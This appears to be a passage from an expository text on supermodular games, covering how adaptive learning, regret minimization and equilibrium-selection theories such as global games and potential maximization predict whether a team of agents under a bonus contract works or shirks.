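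The condition mainly requires that very old observations eventually stop mattering. Best-response dynamics, fictitious play and Bayesian learning all satisfy it. Players who keep experimenting violate it on the days they experiment, but the theorem still applies to the other days.

Let x̲ and x̄ be the lowest and highest profiles in the game, and let B̲ and B̄ again give the players' smallest and largest best responses. Theorem 8 states that for every k there is a date after which play x(t) satisfies

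B̲ᵏ(x̲) ≤ x(t) ≤ B̄ᵏ(x̄).

The proof is by induction on k. For k = 0 the bounds are the lowest and highest profiles, so they always hold. Suppose that from some date T onwards play stays within the bounds for k − 1. Eventually each player chooses only actions he can justify by play since T. By the lemma behind Theorem 5, such actions lie between the smallest best responses to the lower bound and the largest best responses to the upper bound, which are the bounds for k.

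As k grows, the bounds converge to the smallest and largest equilibria. In a finite game they reach them in finitely many steps, so play eventually stays in the interval between them. If the game has only one equilibrium, every adaptive process converges to it. Echenique (2001), in *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities*, proved a near converse for finite games with a single pure equilibrium and unique best responses. If simultaneous best responses never cycle in such a game, some order on the profiles makes the best responses nondecreasing. He also proved that a game with several equilibria always has such an order, with one equilibrium as the largest profile and another as the smallest.

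When there are several equilibria, play can stay between the smallest and largest without settling on any of them. In the minimum-effort game from the previous section, a player's best response is to match the other's effort. If the two players start at 0.2 and 0.8 and revise at the same time, they swap efforts every period and never choose the same effort. Theorem 8 implies only that their efforts lie between 0 and 1. Olszewski derived bounds that depend on the starting profile. In this example the bounds are 0.2 and 0.8, which are both equilibrium effort levels.

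### Where the team starts

The starting point also matters for the four identical agents with bonuses of 5. Each gains from working if all three colleagues work, is indifferent if two do, and loses if fewer do. Suppose that an indifferent agent works, as it would with a bonus slightly above 5, and that each agent responds to what the others did in the previous round.

| Agents at work at the start | If all revise together | If one revises at a time |
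|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Nobody works | Nobody works |
| 2 | The two pairs swap places for ever | Everyone or nobody works |
| 3 or 4 | Everyone works | Everyone works |

When two agents work and two shirk, and all four revise one at a time, the first to revise decides the outcome. If he is a worker, he sees only one colleague working and stops. The other worker then stops too, and the principal's expected income is 2. If he is a shirker, he sees two colleagues working and joins them. The other shirker then joins too, and the expected income is 32. If the order of revision is random, each outcome has probability 1/2.

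Fictitious play has a similar threshold. An agent who believes that each colleague works independently with probability q expects a net gain from working of

0.25(1 + q)³ − 1,

which is positive when q is above about 0.59. If the agents have seen one another work on 60% of past days, they all work, the observed frequency rises, and they continue to work. If they have seen 58%, they all stop. The threshold is the probability in the team's mixed equilibrium, so small disturbances push play away from that equilibrium in one direction or the other.

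According to *Supermodular mechanism design* (Mathevet, 2010), Echenique and Edlin proved in 2004 that this instability is general. Mixed equilibria of supermodular games are locally unstable under adaptive rules such as Cournot's and fictitious play, provided the rules are monotone. The largest and smallest equilibria, by contrast, are stable in Echenique's earlier analysis of games with a parameter. A principal can still use the mixed equilibrium to work out how much confidence the team needs. Raising the bonuses from 5 to 8 lowers the required q from 0.59 to 0.36.

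### Which equilibria can a team reach?

Neary (2026), in *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games*, worked out how far best responses can move play from any starting point. He considers players with two actions and unique best responses, and notes that most of his results extend to longer ordered lists of actions. His main tools are two restricted adjustment processes. In contagion up, only players who want to switch to the higher action may revise, and they do so until none is left. Contagion down is the same process for switches to the lower action.

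The order in which players revise does not affect where either process stops. When one player moves up, the others' incentive to move up can only get stronger, so everyone who wants to move up at some stage eventually does. U(x) denotes the profile where contagion up from x stops, and D(x) denotes the profile where contagion down from x stops.

Neither profile need be an equilibrium, because some players may want to move down after contagion up, or up after contagion down. But running one process after the other always produces an equilibrium. Once contagion down has stopped, nobody wants to lower his action, and later upward moves by others cannot make him want to. So U(D(x)) is an equilibrium, and by the symmetric argument so is D(U(x)). Neary proves that U(D(x)) is the smallest equilibrium that players can reach from x by revising one at a time in any order, and that D(U(x)) is the largest.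 He calls the set of equilibria between these two, inclusive, the equilibrium envelope of x.

He illustrates this with six players in a network. Players 1, 6, 2, 4 and 5 form a line in that order, and player 3 is attached to player 2. Each player wants the high action if more than 60% of his neighbours take it. There are four pure equilibria:

- nobody takes the high action;
- players 2, 3, 4 and 5 take it;
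- players 1, 2, 3 and 6 take it;
- everybody takes it.

Suppose players 2, 4, 5 and 6 start with the high action and players 1 and 3 with the low one. Then only players 1, 3 and 6 want to change, and which equilibria can be reached depends on which of them moves first.

| First to revise | Smallest reachable equilibrium | Largest reachable equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | Nobody high | Everybody high |
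| Player 1, moving up | Everybody high | Everybody high |
| Player 3, moving up | Players 2, 3, 4 and 5 high | Everybody high |
| Player 6, moving down | Nobody high | Players 2, 3, 4 and 5 high |

Player 1 has only one neighbour, but his move determines the outcome for all six players. When he moves up, player 6 has a reason to stay high. Player 6's action keeps player 2 high, and player 3 eventually follows player 2.

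The players may be unable to reach some equilibria inside the envelope. From the same start, they can never reach the equilibrium in which only 1, 2, 3 and 6 are high. Player 4 would have to move down, which he does only after player 2 has moved down. Player 2 moves down only while player 3 is still low. After that, players 2 and 3 cannot both end up high, because player 3 moves up only after player 2 does, and player 2 needs two high neighbours.

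Neary also proves that the envelope never widens as players revise, even if several revise at once. Each best response may rule out some final outcomes but cannot bring back any already ruled out. In the four-agent team with two at work, if the agents always revise simultaneously, play never settles and the envelope stays at its full width. A principal who can influence the order in which agents reconsider their effort has the most to gain from doing so early, while the envelope is wide.

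### Agents who minimize regret

Theorem 8 concerns players who respond to others' recent behaviour, but many learning algorithms are designed to achieve low regret. A player's regret is the difference between what he would have earned by taking the best single action in every past round and what he did earn. If every player's average regret falls to zero, the observed frequencies of the action profiles approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a distribution over action profiles under which no player would gain by committing to one fixed action before the profile is drawn. A correlated equilibrium meets the stricter condition that no player can gain by switching actions even after he learns which action was drawn for him.

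For agents who either work or shirk, the two tests are the same. Committing to shirk changes an agent's behaviour only when he would otherwise have worked, so it has the same effect as disobeying the recommendation to work. Theorem 5 bounds all correlated equilibria, so a work-or-shirk team that minimizes regret also ends up between its smallest and largest Nash equilibria.

With more than two actions, the bounds can fail badly. *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Agent 1 can do task 1 at a cost of 0.75, task 2 at a cost of 8.5, both, or neither. Agent 2 can do task 3 at a cost of 0.25. The project yields 10 if they do all three tasks, 5.5 if they do only tasks 1 and 2, and 1 if they do task 2 alone or task 3 with one other task. Otherwise it yields nothing. The principal pays agent 1 a share of 0.925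 and agent 2 a share of 1/18.

This contract creates a supermodular game with a single equilibrium, in which nobody does any task. For agent 1, doing both of his tasks always pays less than doing task 1 alone, and doing task 2 alone always loses money. Agent 1 therefore rules out task 2, which means agent 2 cannot recover the cost of task 3. Without task 3, agent 1 has no reason to do task 1.

Yet there is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the agents do all three tasks with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2. When they work, agent 1 earns 9.25 − 9.25 = 0. He could earn 0.175 by skipping task 2, so the distribution is not a correlated equilibrium. But if he committed to doing only task 1, he would also bear its cost of 0.75 when agent 2 is idle, and his average payoff would be 0.8 × 0.925 − 0.75 = −0.01, less than the 0 he gets in the equilibrium. Agent 2 cannot gain by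 committing to a fixed action either.

Zero regret alone therefore does not keep play below the largest equilibrium, but particular algorithms may. For example, if agent 1 gave each action a weight that grew exponentially with what he would have earned from it so far, he would soon stop choosing to do both tasks together, because doing task 1 alone would have earned him more in every round.

This odd distribution gives the principal about 0.16 on average, whereas no contract gives her a positive payoff in a pure equilibrium. The tasks are worth more than they cost only when the agents do all three, and for that to be a pure equilibrium, the agents must get shares of at least 17/18 and 1/18, which add up to the entire reward.

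Dütting and colleagues also measure how much a principal can gain in general from equilibria other than pure ones, when she chooses the contract and the agents play the equilibrium she prefers. If rewards are supermodular and each agent either works or shirks, she gains nothing. Suppose that, starting from any contract and any coarse correlated equilibrium, she keeps the shares of all agents who sometimes work and pays the others nothing. Working is worth most to each paid agent when all the other paid agents work, so all of them working is a pure equilibrium, and the principal does at least as well in it as in the original equilibrium. When agents have more than two actions, she still gains nothing from correlated equilibria, but the three-task example shows that coarse correlated equilibria can multiply her payoff by an arbitrarily large factor.

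The results differ when rewards are submodular, so that efforts are substitutes and an action adds less when agents are already taking more of the others. The best coarse correlated equilibrium is then better than the best pure equilibrium by at most a constant factor. The principal can also protect herself against bad learning outcomes. If she multiplies all shares by γ > 1 and adds any small positive amount, every coarse correlated equilibrium yields at least ½(1 − 1/γ) of the project's original expected reward. Doubling the shares guarantees about a quarter of it. The paper uses this to construct contracts that give the principal a constant fraction of the best she could get in every learning outcome.

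Doubling the bonuses would not protect the principal of the four-agent team, in which the agents' efforts are complements. Even with bonuses of 15, "all shirk" remains an equilibrium, and in that equilibrium success is one sixteenth as likely as when all work.

### Choosing payments so that learning converges

A designer who controls the payments can sometimes turn a game in which learning fails into a supermodular one. Chen did this in 2002 for public goods, assuming that participants know one another's preferences. Mathevet extended the approach to private information and called it supermodular mechanism design.

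In his leading example, a principal chooses the level x of a public good for two agents. Each agent i knows his own type θᵢ, a number between 0 and 1 that affects how much he values the good, and reports a type to the principal. The agents value the good at θ₁x − x² and θ₂x + x²/2, so the efficient level is θ₁ + θ₂. A standard scheme charges or pays each agent according to the expected effect of his report on the other agent. Truthful reporting is then an equilibrium, but learning may not lead there. If agent 2 exaggerates by a small amount on average, agent 1 wants to understate by twice that amount. If agent 1 exaggerates, agent 2 wants to exaggerate equally. Repeated best responses therefore cycle from any start except the truth.

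Mathevet adds to agent i's payment the term

ρᵢ · (i's report) · (j's report − j's average type).

An agent who reports a high type earns more if the other's report is above average and less if it is below. The term averages zero when the other agent is truthful, so truthful reporting remains an equilibrium. If each ρᵢ is large enough, each agent wants to raise his report when the other does, and the game is supermodular. In this example, that requires ρ₁ ≥ 2 and ρ₂ ≥ −1.

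Making the terms larger than necessary is harmful because it can make biases grow from round to round. Agent 1's best bias is now (ρ₁ − 2) times agent 2's average bias, as long as his report stays between 0 and 1, and agent 2's is (1 + ρ₂) times agent 1's. Biases shrink when the product of these two factors is below 1 and grow when it is above 1.

| ρ₁ | ρ₂ | Smallest equilibrium | Largest equilibrium |
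|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −0.5 | Both tell the truth | Both tell the truth |
| 3.2 | 0.5 | Agents understate by up to about 0.47 and 0.55 | Agents overstate by up to about 0.47 and 0.55 |
| 4 | 1 | Both always report 0 | Both always report 1 |

Truth-telling is an equilibrium in every row, but in the last two it is unstable, and most adaptive processes that start near it move towards one of the extremes. Mathevet proves that stronger complementarities can widen the interval between the extreme equilibria but never narrow it. The designer should therefore add just enough complementarity to make the game supermodular. He shows that such payments exist when the functions involved are smooth and the others' types affect an agent's outcome only through a single aggregate number. In the example they are ρ₁ = 2 and ρ₂ = −1, which make each agent's best report independent of the other's. Weaker complementarities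 also often speed up learning.

The method has drawbacks. The added payments cancel only on average, so they expose agents to risk. This does not matter to the agents in Mathevet's model, who care only about expected money. With two agents, the payments may also fail to balance. In the example, payments that always sum to zero would require ρ₁ + ρ₂ = 0, but ρ₁ + ρ₂ must be at least 1. With three or more agents, a designer who wants an efficient decision can balance the budget under mild conditions.

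### The cost of computing an equilibrium

An analyst can run the same iteration on a computer to predict a contract's possible outcomes. With d players who have N actions each, iteration from the top or the bottom takes at most d(N − 1) steps, because every step moves at least one player by at least one action. For 100 agents who work or shirk, the limit is 100 steps from each end. This limit becomes large when players have many actions, as when they set prices in cents.

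An analyst who needs only some equilibrium can often find one much faster by binary search. For a nondecreasing function f on the numbers from 1 to N, she evaluates f at the midpoint m. If f(m) is above m, then f maps the upper half into itself, so the upper half contains a fixed point and she can discard the rest. Repeating this takes about 20 evaluations for a million actions. With d dimensions, she fixes the last coordinate at its midpoint, solves the smaller problem in the same way, and then checks whether the last coordinate should move up or down. This takes about (log N)ᵈ evaluations, a bound that Dang, Qi and Ye established in 2012.

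*Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (Etessami, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) showed that no method can do substantially better for general nondecreasing functions in two dimensions. But about log N evaluations are enough for a game between two players with one-dimensional actions, because each player's best response depends only on the other's action.

Such a search may find an equilibrium anywhere between the smallest and the largest. Finding the largest is much harder, even in one dimension. Suppose f maps 0 to itself and maps each whole number above 0 either to itself or to the number just below. An analyst who can only evaluate f may have to try almost every number to find the largest fixed point, because the value of f at one number gives no information about its value at the others. Etessami and colleagues turn any such function into a supermodular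 game by giving player 1 the payoff −(x − y)² and player 2 the payoff −(f(x) − y)², where x and y are their actions. Player 1's best response is to copy player 2, and player 2's is to play f(x), so the equilibria are the fixed points of f.

The difficulty remains even when f is given by a formula. Suppose each number encodes an assignment of true or false to the variables of a logical formula, and f maps a number to itself exactly when its assignment makes the formula true. Anyone who could find the largest equilibrium quickly could then quickly tell whether any assignment makes the formula true, which is a standard NP-hard problem. Real players who started from their highest actions and followed best responses would come down one action at a time, and might need a million rounds or more to reach the equilibrium.

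Etessami and colleagues, in a July 2026 revision of their paper, review several newer results on the easier task of finding any equilibrium. For four dimensions, the original search needs about (log N)⁴ evaluations. Chen and Li reduced the exponent to 3 in 2022, and Chen, Li and Yannakakis reduced it to 2 in 2026. Their bound for d dimensions has exponent ⌈(d − 1)/3⌉ + 1, so it still grows exponentially with d. The best lower bound, which Brânzei and colleagues proved in 2025, is only about d(log N)²/log d. The gap was still open at the time of the revision.

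A principal who wants to know every equilibrium that her contract permits can use an algorithm that Echenique published in 2007. It finds the smallest equilibrium, forces one player to take a higher action, lets the others adjust upwards, and checks whether the result is an equilibrium when the restriction is removed. It then repeats this for the other players and from the new stopping points. In the team with unequal costs and bonuses of 10, only agent 1 works in the smallest equilibrium. Forcing agent 2 to work makes agent 3 work too, and vice versa. Either way, the result is the largest equilibrium, so there is no pure equilibrium between the smallest and the largest.

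The principal can check whether a contract has a single pure equilibrium by iterating best responses from the largest and smallest action profiles and comparing the results. For n agents who each work or shirk, this takes at most 2n steps. Dang, Qi and Ye proved that the corresponding question for general nondecreasing functions is coNP-hard, so a fast method is unlikely to exist for games with very many actions.

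## Theories of which equilibrium will be played

Best-response iteration finds the extreme equilibria under a contract, but the principal still has to decide which one to expect. Suppose she offers each of the four identical agents a bonus of b, and effort costs each agent 1. "All work" is an equilibrium when b is at least 2.5, but "all shirk" also remains an equilibrium up to b = 20, which is more than she can afford.

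Stricter versions of Nash equilibrium do not help much in choosing between the team's two equilibria. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) points out that a strict equilibrium, in which each player would lose by deviating alone, survives even the most demanding of the established refinements. Both of the team's equilibria are strict for any bonus above 2.5 and below 20, so we need an assumption about what the agents believe about one another to choose between them.

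### The equilibrium that everyone prefers

The simplest assumption is that the agents play the equilibrium they all like best. One equilibrium Pareto-dominates another if it is better for some players and worse for none. With a bonus for success, each agent benefits when his colleagues work, whatever he does himself. Economists call this property positive spillovers, and by Theorem 7 it makes the largest equilibrium the best one for every agent. If the agents always play the largest equilibrium, the principal can offer each of them a bonus of 2.5 and expect a profit of 0.80 × (60 − 10) = 40.

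Van Damme and Carlsson connect this view with Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining. The players know that they would talk each other into the better equilibrium if they could communicate, so they can reach the same conclusion without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson object that this comes close to assuming that the group reasons as one person, although each player decides alone. As a counterexample, they offer a bet in which you win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if that person declines. Both accepting is the Pareto-dominant equilibrium, but accepting makes sense only if you are at least 90% sure that the other person will accept. They suspect that many people would hesitate even after discussing it.

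Selecting an equilibrium by Pareto dominance requires each agent to know the others' payoffs and to be confident that the others will act on that knowledge. In their 1988 general theory of equilibrium selection, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten ranked Pareto dominance above considerations of risk, although they knew that its justification was questionable.

### Agreements among the agents

Agents who can talk have a better chance of reaching the largest equilibrium. With bonuses of 5, each agent expects 0.25 when all shirk. If only two agents agreed to work, each would get 5 × 0.20 − 1 = 0, so a pair has no reason to agree. Three would get 1 each, and four would get 3 each. An agreement among all four needs no enforcement, because an agent who broke it would get 2 instead of 3.

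Milgrom and Roberts (1996), in *Coalition-Proofness and Correlation with Arbitrary Communication Possibilities*, studied such agreements in general. Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, summarize Milgrom and Roberts's result that in games with strategic complementarities and positive spillovers, no group of players can gain by jointly leaving the largest equilibrium. This result counts only joint deviations that no member would then want to abandon. A related property, coalition-proofness, holds whichever groups of players can communicate.

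These results show that the agents have no reason to renegotiate an agreement to work, but not that they will believe one another when they make it. Joseph Farrell argued that a promise is credible if the speaker would want to keep it once the listeners believed it. "I will work" passes this test when the bonus is 5. Robert Aumann proposed a stricter test, under which a promise is not credible if the speaker would want the listeners to believe it even when he intended to break it. "I will work" fails this test because an agent who intends to shirk gets 5 × 0.40 = 2 if his colleagues believe him and work, but 0.25 if they all shirk. He would make the same promise as an agent who intends to work, so the promise conveys no information.

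Baliga and Morris note that every game with positive spillovers fails Aumann's test, so every bonus for team success does too. But the test may be too strict. An agent who was sure his colleagues believed him would prefer to keep his word and get 3, and would plan to shirk only if he doubted they would believe him. Farrell and Aumann therefore disagree mainly about how much the agents initially trust one another's word.

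Aumann's objection is stronger when agents have private information. In Baliga and Morris's main example, two firms decide whether to invest, and each receives 100 if both do. Firm 2's cost of investing is 90. Firm 1's cost is 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5, and only firm 1 knows which. Each firm also receives a spillover of s if the other invests. Without communication, firm 2 can expect at most 4/5 × 10 − 1/5 × 90 = −10 from investing, so neither firm invests.

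Now suppose that firm 1 can announce its cost. If s is −1, a high-cost firm 1 does not want firm 2 to invest, so it tells the truth, and both firms invest when firm 1's cost is low. If s is +1, a high-cost firm 1 would like firm 2 to invest and would claim to have a low cost. Firm 2 therefore has no reason to believe the claim, and in every equilibrium neither firm invests. Raising the spillover from −1 to +1 thus prevents joint investment, even though it makes joint investment more valuable to both firms.

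Other models of communication are more favourable to the best equilibrium. *Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (Heller and Kuzmics, 2020) studied coordination games in which players talk before they play and have private preferences over the outcomes they could coordinate on. In the equilibria that survive renegotiation, the players never miscoordinate, and they choose the outcome they both prefer whenever there is one. Schlag and Vida (2015) distinguished talk about future plans from talk about past actions. The distinction matters in a team because an agent who has already shirked can only gain by claiming that he worked, while one who has yet to choose can still keep his promise. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested Aumann's conjecture in the laboratory, and Baliga and Morris read the evidence as favouring Farrell when payoffs are common knowledge.

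### A small chance that a colleague shirks

The contract that looks best under Pareto dominance fails if an agent has any doubt that all the others will work, because that agent will then shirk. At a bonus of exactly 2.5, an agent's net gain from working is −0.875, −0.75, −0.5 or 0, depending on whether zero, one, two or three colleagues work. Shirking is better unless all three colleagues work, in which case the two actions are equally good, so shirking weakly dominates working. An equilibrium is admissible if no player uses a weakly dominated action, so "all work" is inadmissible at this bonus.

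*Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection* (He, Sun and Xu, 2026) gives a similar example with two players, in which the largest equilibrium uses weakly dominated actions and the smallest does not. The paper applies Selten's trembling-hand perfection, which is a stronger requirement than admissibility. An equilibrium is perfect if each player's action remains a best response when the others make mistakes, for some pattern of mistakes in which every action has positive probability and the probability of a mistake shrinks to zero.

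Their main theorem concerns games in which players have private information, or types. A monotone equilibrium, in which a player with a higher type never takes a lower action, can still be implausible. For instance, suppose one bidder in a first-price auction values the object at no more than 5 and the other at 7 or more. There is a monotone equilibrium in which the first bids 5 and the second bids 6, but the first bidder gains nothing by bidding 5 and risks overpaying.

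He and colleagues prove that a perfect monotone equilibrium exists if, whenever the other players use monotone strategies, each player's expected payoff is supermodular in his own action and has increasing differences in his own action and type. The weaker single-crossing conditions are not enough. In one counterexample, a higher type has more reason to take the higher action against one choice by the opponent and less reason against the other. These effects cancel exactly in the only monotone equilibrium, but even the slightest tremble stops them from cancelling.

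The theorem covers a team whose members privately know their own effort costs, if we count a low cost as a high type. The costs must be independent or, roughly, tend to be low together. Then, in at least one perfect equilibrium, each agent works when his cost is below his own cutoff. But the theorem does not rule out several such equilibria, and in the original team both "all work" and "all shirk" are perfect at any bonus strictly between 2.5 and 20.

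Sobel (2019), in *Iterated weak dominance and interval-dominance supermodular games*, studied what happens when players repeatedly delete weakly dominated actions. In a finite supermodular game, the surviving actions still lie between two equilibria, but the bounds can be tighter than those of Theorem 5. Best-response iteration again finds these bounds, but now the upper sequence uses the smallest best responses and the lower sequence the largest, apart from actions that are equivalent for the player.

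At a bonus of 2.5, each agent is indifferent between working and shirking when all his colleagues work, so the upper sequence falls from "all work" to "all shirk" in one step. The principal's expected income falls from 40 to 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. At a bonus of 20, only "all work" survives. Sobel warns that the deletions can eliminate the equilibrium everyone prefers, though it usually survives in standard applications with positive spillovers.

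The order of deletion can also matter. Suppose that agents 1 to 3 receive bonuses of 20 and agent 4 receives 2.5. If we first delete shirking for agents 1 to 3, agent 4 knows that they will all work and is indifferent, so both of his actions survive. If we first delete working for agent 4, only shirking survives for him. Sobel cites a condition under which the order is essentially irrelevant, which is that whenever a player is indifferent between two of his actions, the other players are indifferent between them too. Teams violate this condition because colleagues benefit from an indifferent agent's effort.

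Admissibility only requires an agent to know his own payoffs and not rule out any choice by his colleagues. Repeated deletion also requires him to know their payoffs and trust their reasoning. Learning can sometimes replace this knowledge. Sobel shows that play approaches his tighter bounds if players always choose actions that make sense when every recently used action has some chance of recurring. He does not think all learning is this cautious, and he cites plausible evolutionary models in which weakly dominated actions persist.

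The principal can satisfy admissibility very cheaply. With a bonus of 2.51, an agent gains a net 0.004 from working when three colleagues work, so working is no longer weakly dominated. But if the colleagues choose independently, the agent will work only if he believes each of them will work with a probability of at least 99.7%, and few principals would want to rely on that much confidence.

### When the agents have no reason to expect either equilibrium

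Another approach starts from players who are completely unsure which equilibrium the others expect. Van Damme and Carlsson consider a game in which a safe action pays x, and a risky action pays 1 if the other player also takes it and 0 otherwise. If a player thinks the other is equally likely to take either action, the best response is the risky action when x is below 1/2 and the safe action when x is above 1/2. The equilibrium in which both players take that action is called risk-dominant. It also has the larger product of deviation losses, which are what each player would lose by being the only one to deviate.

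With more than two players, there are several ways to model complete uncertainty about what the others will do. Harsanyi and Selten suppose that each agent expects his colleagues all to work, with probability z, or all to shirk. An outside observer who doesn't know z treats it as uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, independently for each agent. With bonuses of 5, an agent works if z is above 3/7, so the observer expects each agent to work with probability 4/7. The agents then adopt the observer's forecast as their initial beliefs. Against colleagues who each work with probability 4/7, an agent's net gain from working is 0.25 × (11/7)³ − 1, or about −0.03, so he shirks and "all shirk" is risk-dominant.

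Other rules assume different beliefs. Werner Güth's 1990 rule compares the products of deviation losses. In the team, this amounts to assuming that the colleagues act as one person and are equally likely to work or shirk. Güth and Kalkofen's 1989 rule compares how much doubt each equilibrium can withstand when the colleagues act independently. Van Damme and Carlsson show that the rules agree for two players but generally differ for more. For the team of four, the rules give the following thresholds.

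| Rule | Belief about the three colleagues | Bonus above which it selects "all work" |
|---|---|---|
| Product of deviation losses | All work or all shirk, with equal probability | 4.44 |
| Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance | Each works independently, with a probability that depends on the bonus | 5.07 |
| Global games | Zero, one, two or three work, with equal probability | 5.33 |
| Güth and Kalkofen's resistance | Each works independently with probability 1/2 | 5.93 |

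With bonuses of 5, only the product rule selects "all work". The four thresholds differ modestly, and all are far above 2.5 and far below 20. Still, choosing among these beliefs looks arbitrary unless something in the situation produces one of them. The theory of global games provides such a reason for the third belief.

### Small errors about payoffs

In a global game, the players do not know the payoffs exactly, and each observes them with a small private error. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) studied games with two players and two actions. They proved that as the errors vanish, repeated deletion of dominated strategies leaves only the risk-dominant equilibrium. Their paper on stag hunt games extends the method to many players with two actions each.

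To apply it to the team, suppose the bonuses are 5 and effort costs every agent the same amount, which could be anything between 0 and 3. Each agent estimates this cost with a small error, and the errors are independent and identically distributed. An agent whose estimate is above 2 shirks whatever he expects of his colleagues, since his effort can earn him at most 5 × 0.40 = 2. An agent whose estimate is below 0.25 works whatever he expects.

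Now consider an agent whose estimate is exactly 2. He is about equally likely to have the lowest, second-lowest, second-highest or highest estimate in the team. He knows that colleagues with higher estimates will shirk. Even if all those with lower estimates work, the number at work is equally likely to be zero, one, two or three. His net gain from working is therefore at most

5 × (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.40)/4 − 2 ≈ 0.94 − 2 < 0.

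He shirks, and so do agents with slightly lower estimates. This lowers the cutoff above which everyone shirks, and repeating the argument at each new cutoff lowers it to about 0.94. The same reasoning raises the cutoff below which everyone works from 0.25 to the same value. This is best-response iteration from the top and the bottom, applied to plans for every possible estimate, and here the two sequences meet.

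If the true cost is 1 and the errors are small, everyone therefore shirks. For a bonus of b, the common cutoff is 0.75b/4, which exceeds 1 when b is above 16/3 (about 5.33). The shape of the error distribution does not affect this threshold.

The result may seem odd, since agents who are almost certain that the cost is 1 also know that "all work" would be an equilibrium. They shirk because of what they believe about each other's estimates, about each other's beliefs about those estimates, and so on. Oyama (2024), in *Global Games*, writes a player's signal as θ + κεᵢ, where θ is the true state, κ sets the size of the error and εᵢ lies between −1/2 and 1/2. If κ is 0.01, two agents' estimates differ by at most 0.01, so each round of deletion lowers the upper cutoff by at most 0.01. Lowering the cutoff from 2 to 1 therefore takes at least 100 rounds. Hardly anyone reasons that far, so the argument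 is more convincing if the agents learn from experience in many similar projects.

The errors must also be private. If all four agents saw the same estimate, each would know what the others had seen, and both equilibria would exist again for any estimate between 0.25 and 2.

In *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003) extend the theory to any number of players and actions. As the errors vanish, only one strategy profile survives repeated deletion. In some games, however, the surviving profile depends on fine details of the error distribution. A principal is unlikely to know these details, so the prediction is most useful when they make no difference. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner give conditions on payoffs that guarantee this.

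### The team's potential

A potential is a single function that captures every player's incentives. When any player changes his action, the potential changes by exactly the amount that his own payoff does. For the team with equal bonuses, such a function is

V = b · p(m) − m,

where m is the number of agents at work. If k colleagues work and an agent joins them, V rises by b · [p(k + 1) − p(k)] − 1, which is his net gain from working. Potential maximization selects the equilibrium where V is highest.

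| Agents at work | V when b = 5 | V when b = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.40 |
| 2 | −1.00 | −0.80 |
| 3 | −1.00 | −0.60 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

Because each additional worker adds more than the last, V is always highest when either everyone works or everyone shirks. It is higher when everyone works if 0.80b − 4 > 0.05b, which again gives b > 16/3.

This threshold equals the one from the global game because the sum and the average of the same numbers have the same sign. Suppose that all agents shirk at first and then start working one at a time. With bonuses of 5, their successive gains are −0.75, −0.50, 0 and +1. Moving from the equilibrium where all shirk to the one where all work changes V by the sum of these gains, −0.25. An agent who thinks that zero, one, two or three colleagues are equally likely to work expects to gain the average of the same four numbers.

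The main difference from Pareto dominance is that the potential leaves out what agents gain from their colleagues' effort, because those gains do not affect an agent's own choice. With bonuses of 5, the team's total payoff is 12 when all work and 1 when all shirk, yet V is higher when all shirk. A principal who relies on potential maximization has to offer each agent a little more than 16/3 and can expect almost 31, compared with 40 at a bonus of 2.5 if the agents always play their favourite equilibrium. If she offers 5 and the agents play the equilibrium that maximizes the potential, they all shirk and she gets only 2.

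If the bonuses differ, we can divide each agent's payoff by his bonus and use p(m) minus the sum of 1/bᵢ over the agents who work. This expression is higher when all four agents work than when all shirk if the four values of 1/bᵢ add up to less than 0.75. When the agents' costs are equal, equal bonuses are the cheapest way to meet this condition.

In the team with costs of 0.4, 1.5, 1.9 and 5, the potential is b · p(m) minus the costs of those who work. It is highest with nobody working if the equal bonus b is below 8, with only agent 1 working if b is between 8 and 11.33, with agents 1 to 3 working if b is between 11.33 and 12.5, and with all four working if b is above 12.5. The principal's best equal bonus is therefore just above 12.5, which gives her an expected income of almost 8. A bonus of 9.5, the best choice if the agents play the largest equilibrium, would bring her only 2.2, less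 than the 3 she could expect without paying anything.

### Robustness to what the agents know

Selecting the equilibrium that maximizes a potential would be arbitrary without results that connect this rule to the agents' information. In 1997, Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris asked whether an equilibrium survives small mistakes in the analyst's description of a game. Suppose the payoffs are very likely to be those in the analyst's model, but the players may have almost any private information about the remaining possibilities. An equilibrium is robust if every such game has an equilibrium in which the players behave almost the same way. Takashi Ui showed in 2001 that an equilibrium is robust if it is the only one that maximizes a potential.

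"All work" is therefore robust when the bonus is above 16/3, and "all shirk" is robust when it is below. A result that Oyama and Takahashi proved in 2020 implies that "all work" is not robust below the threshold. They showed that in supermodular games with two actions per player, with rare exceptions, the equilibrium in which everyone takes the higher action is robust only if the game has a monotone potential. This is a function that is highest at that equilibrium. When a player switches to the higher action, the function rises by no more than a fixed multiple of his own gain.

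Morris and Ui (2026), in *Incomplete Information Robustness*, extended the theory to models in which the players already have private information. The new difficulty is that players' signals can be related in ways that no player can detect from his own signal. In their opening example, two players want to choose the same action in one state and different actions in the other. The states are equally likely and neither player knows which has occurred, so each gets 1/2 on average whatever they do. Suppose each player also privately sees a coin that is equally likely to be heads or tails in both states, but the two coins match in the first state and differ in the second. Neither player learns anything about the state from his own coin, but if both choose one action on heads and the other on tails, they always succeed.

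Morris and Ui construct a nearby game whose only equilibrium resembles this coordinated behaviour, so no ordinary equilibrium of the original game is robust. They therefore allow predictions that include such hidden correlation. Their main theorem implies that, in a game with a potential, the set of predictions that maximize the potential's expected value is robust.

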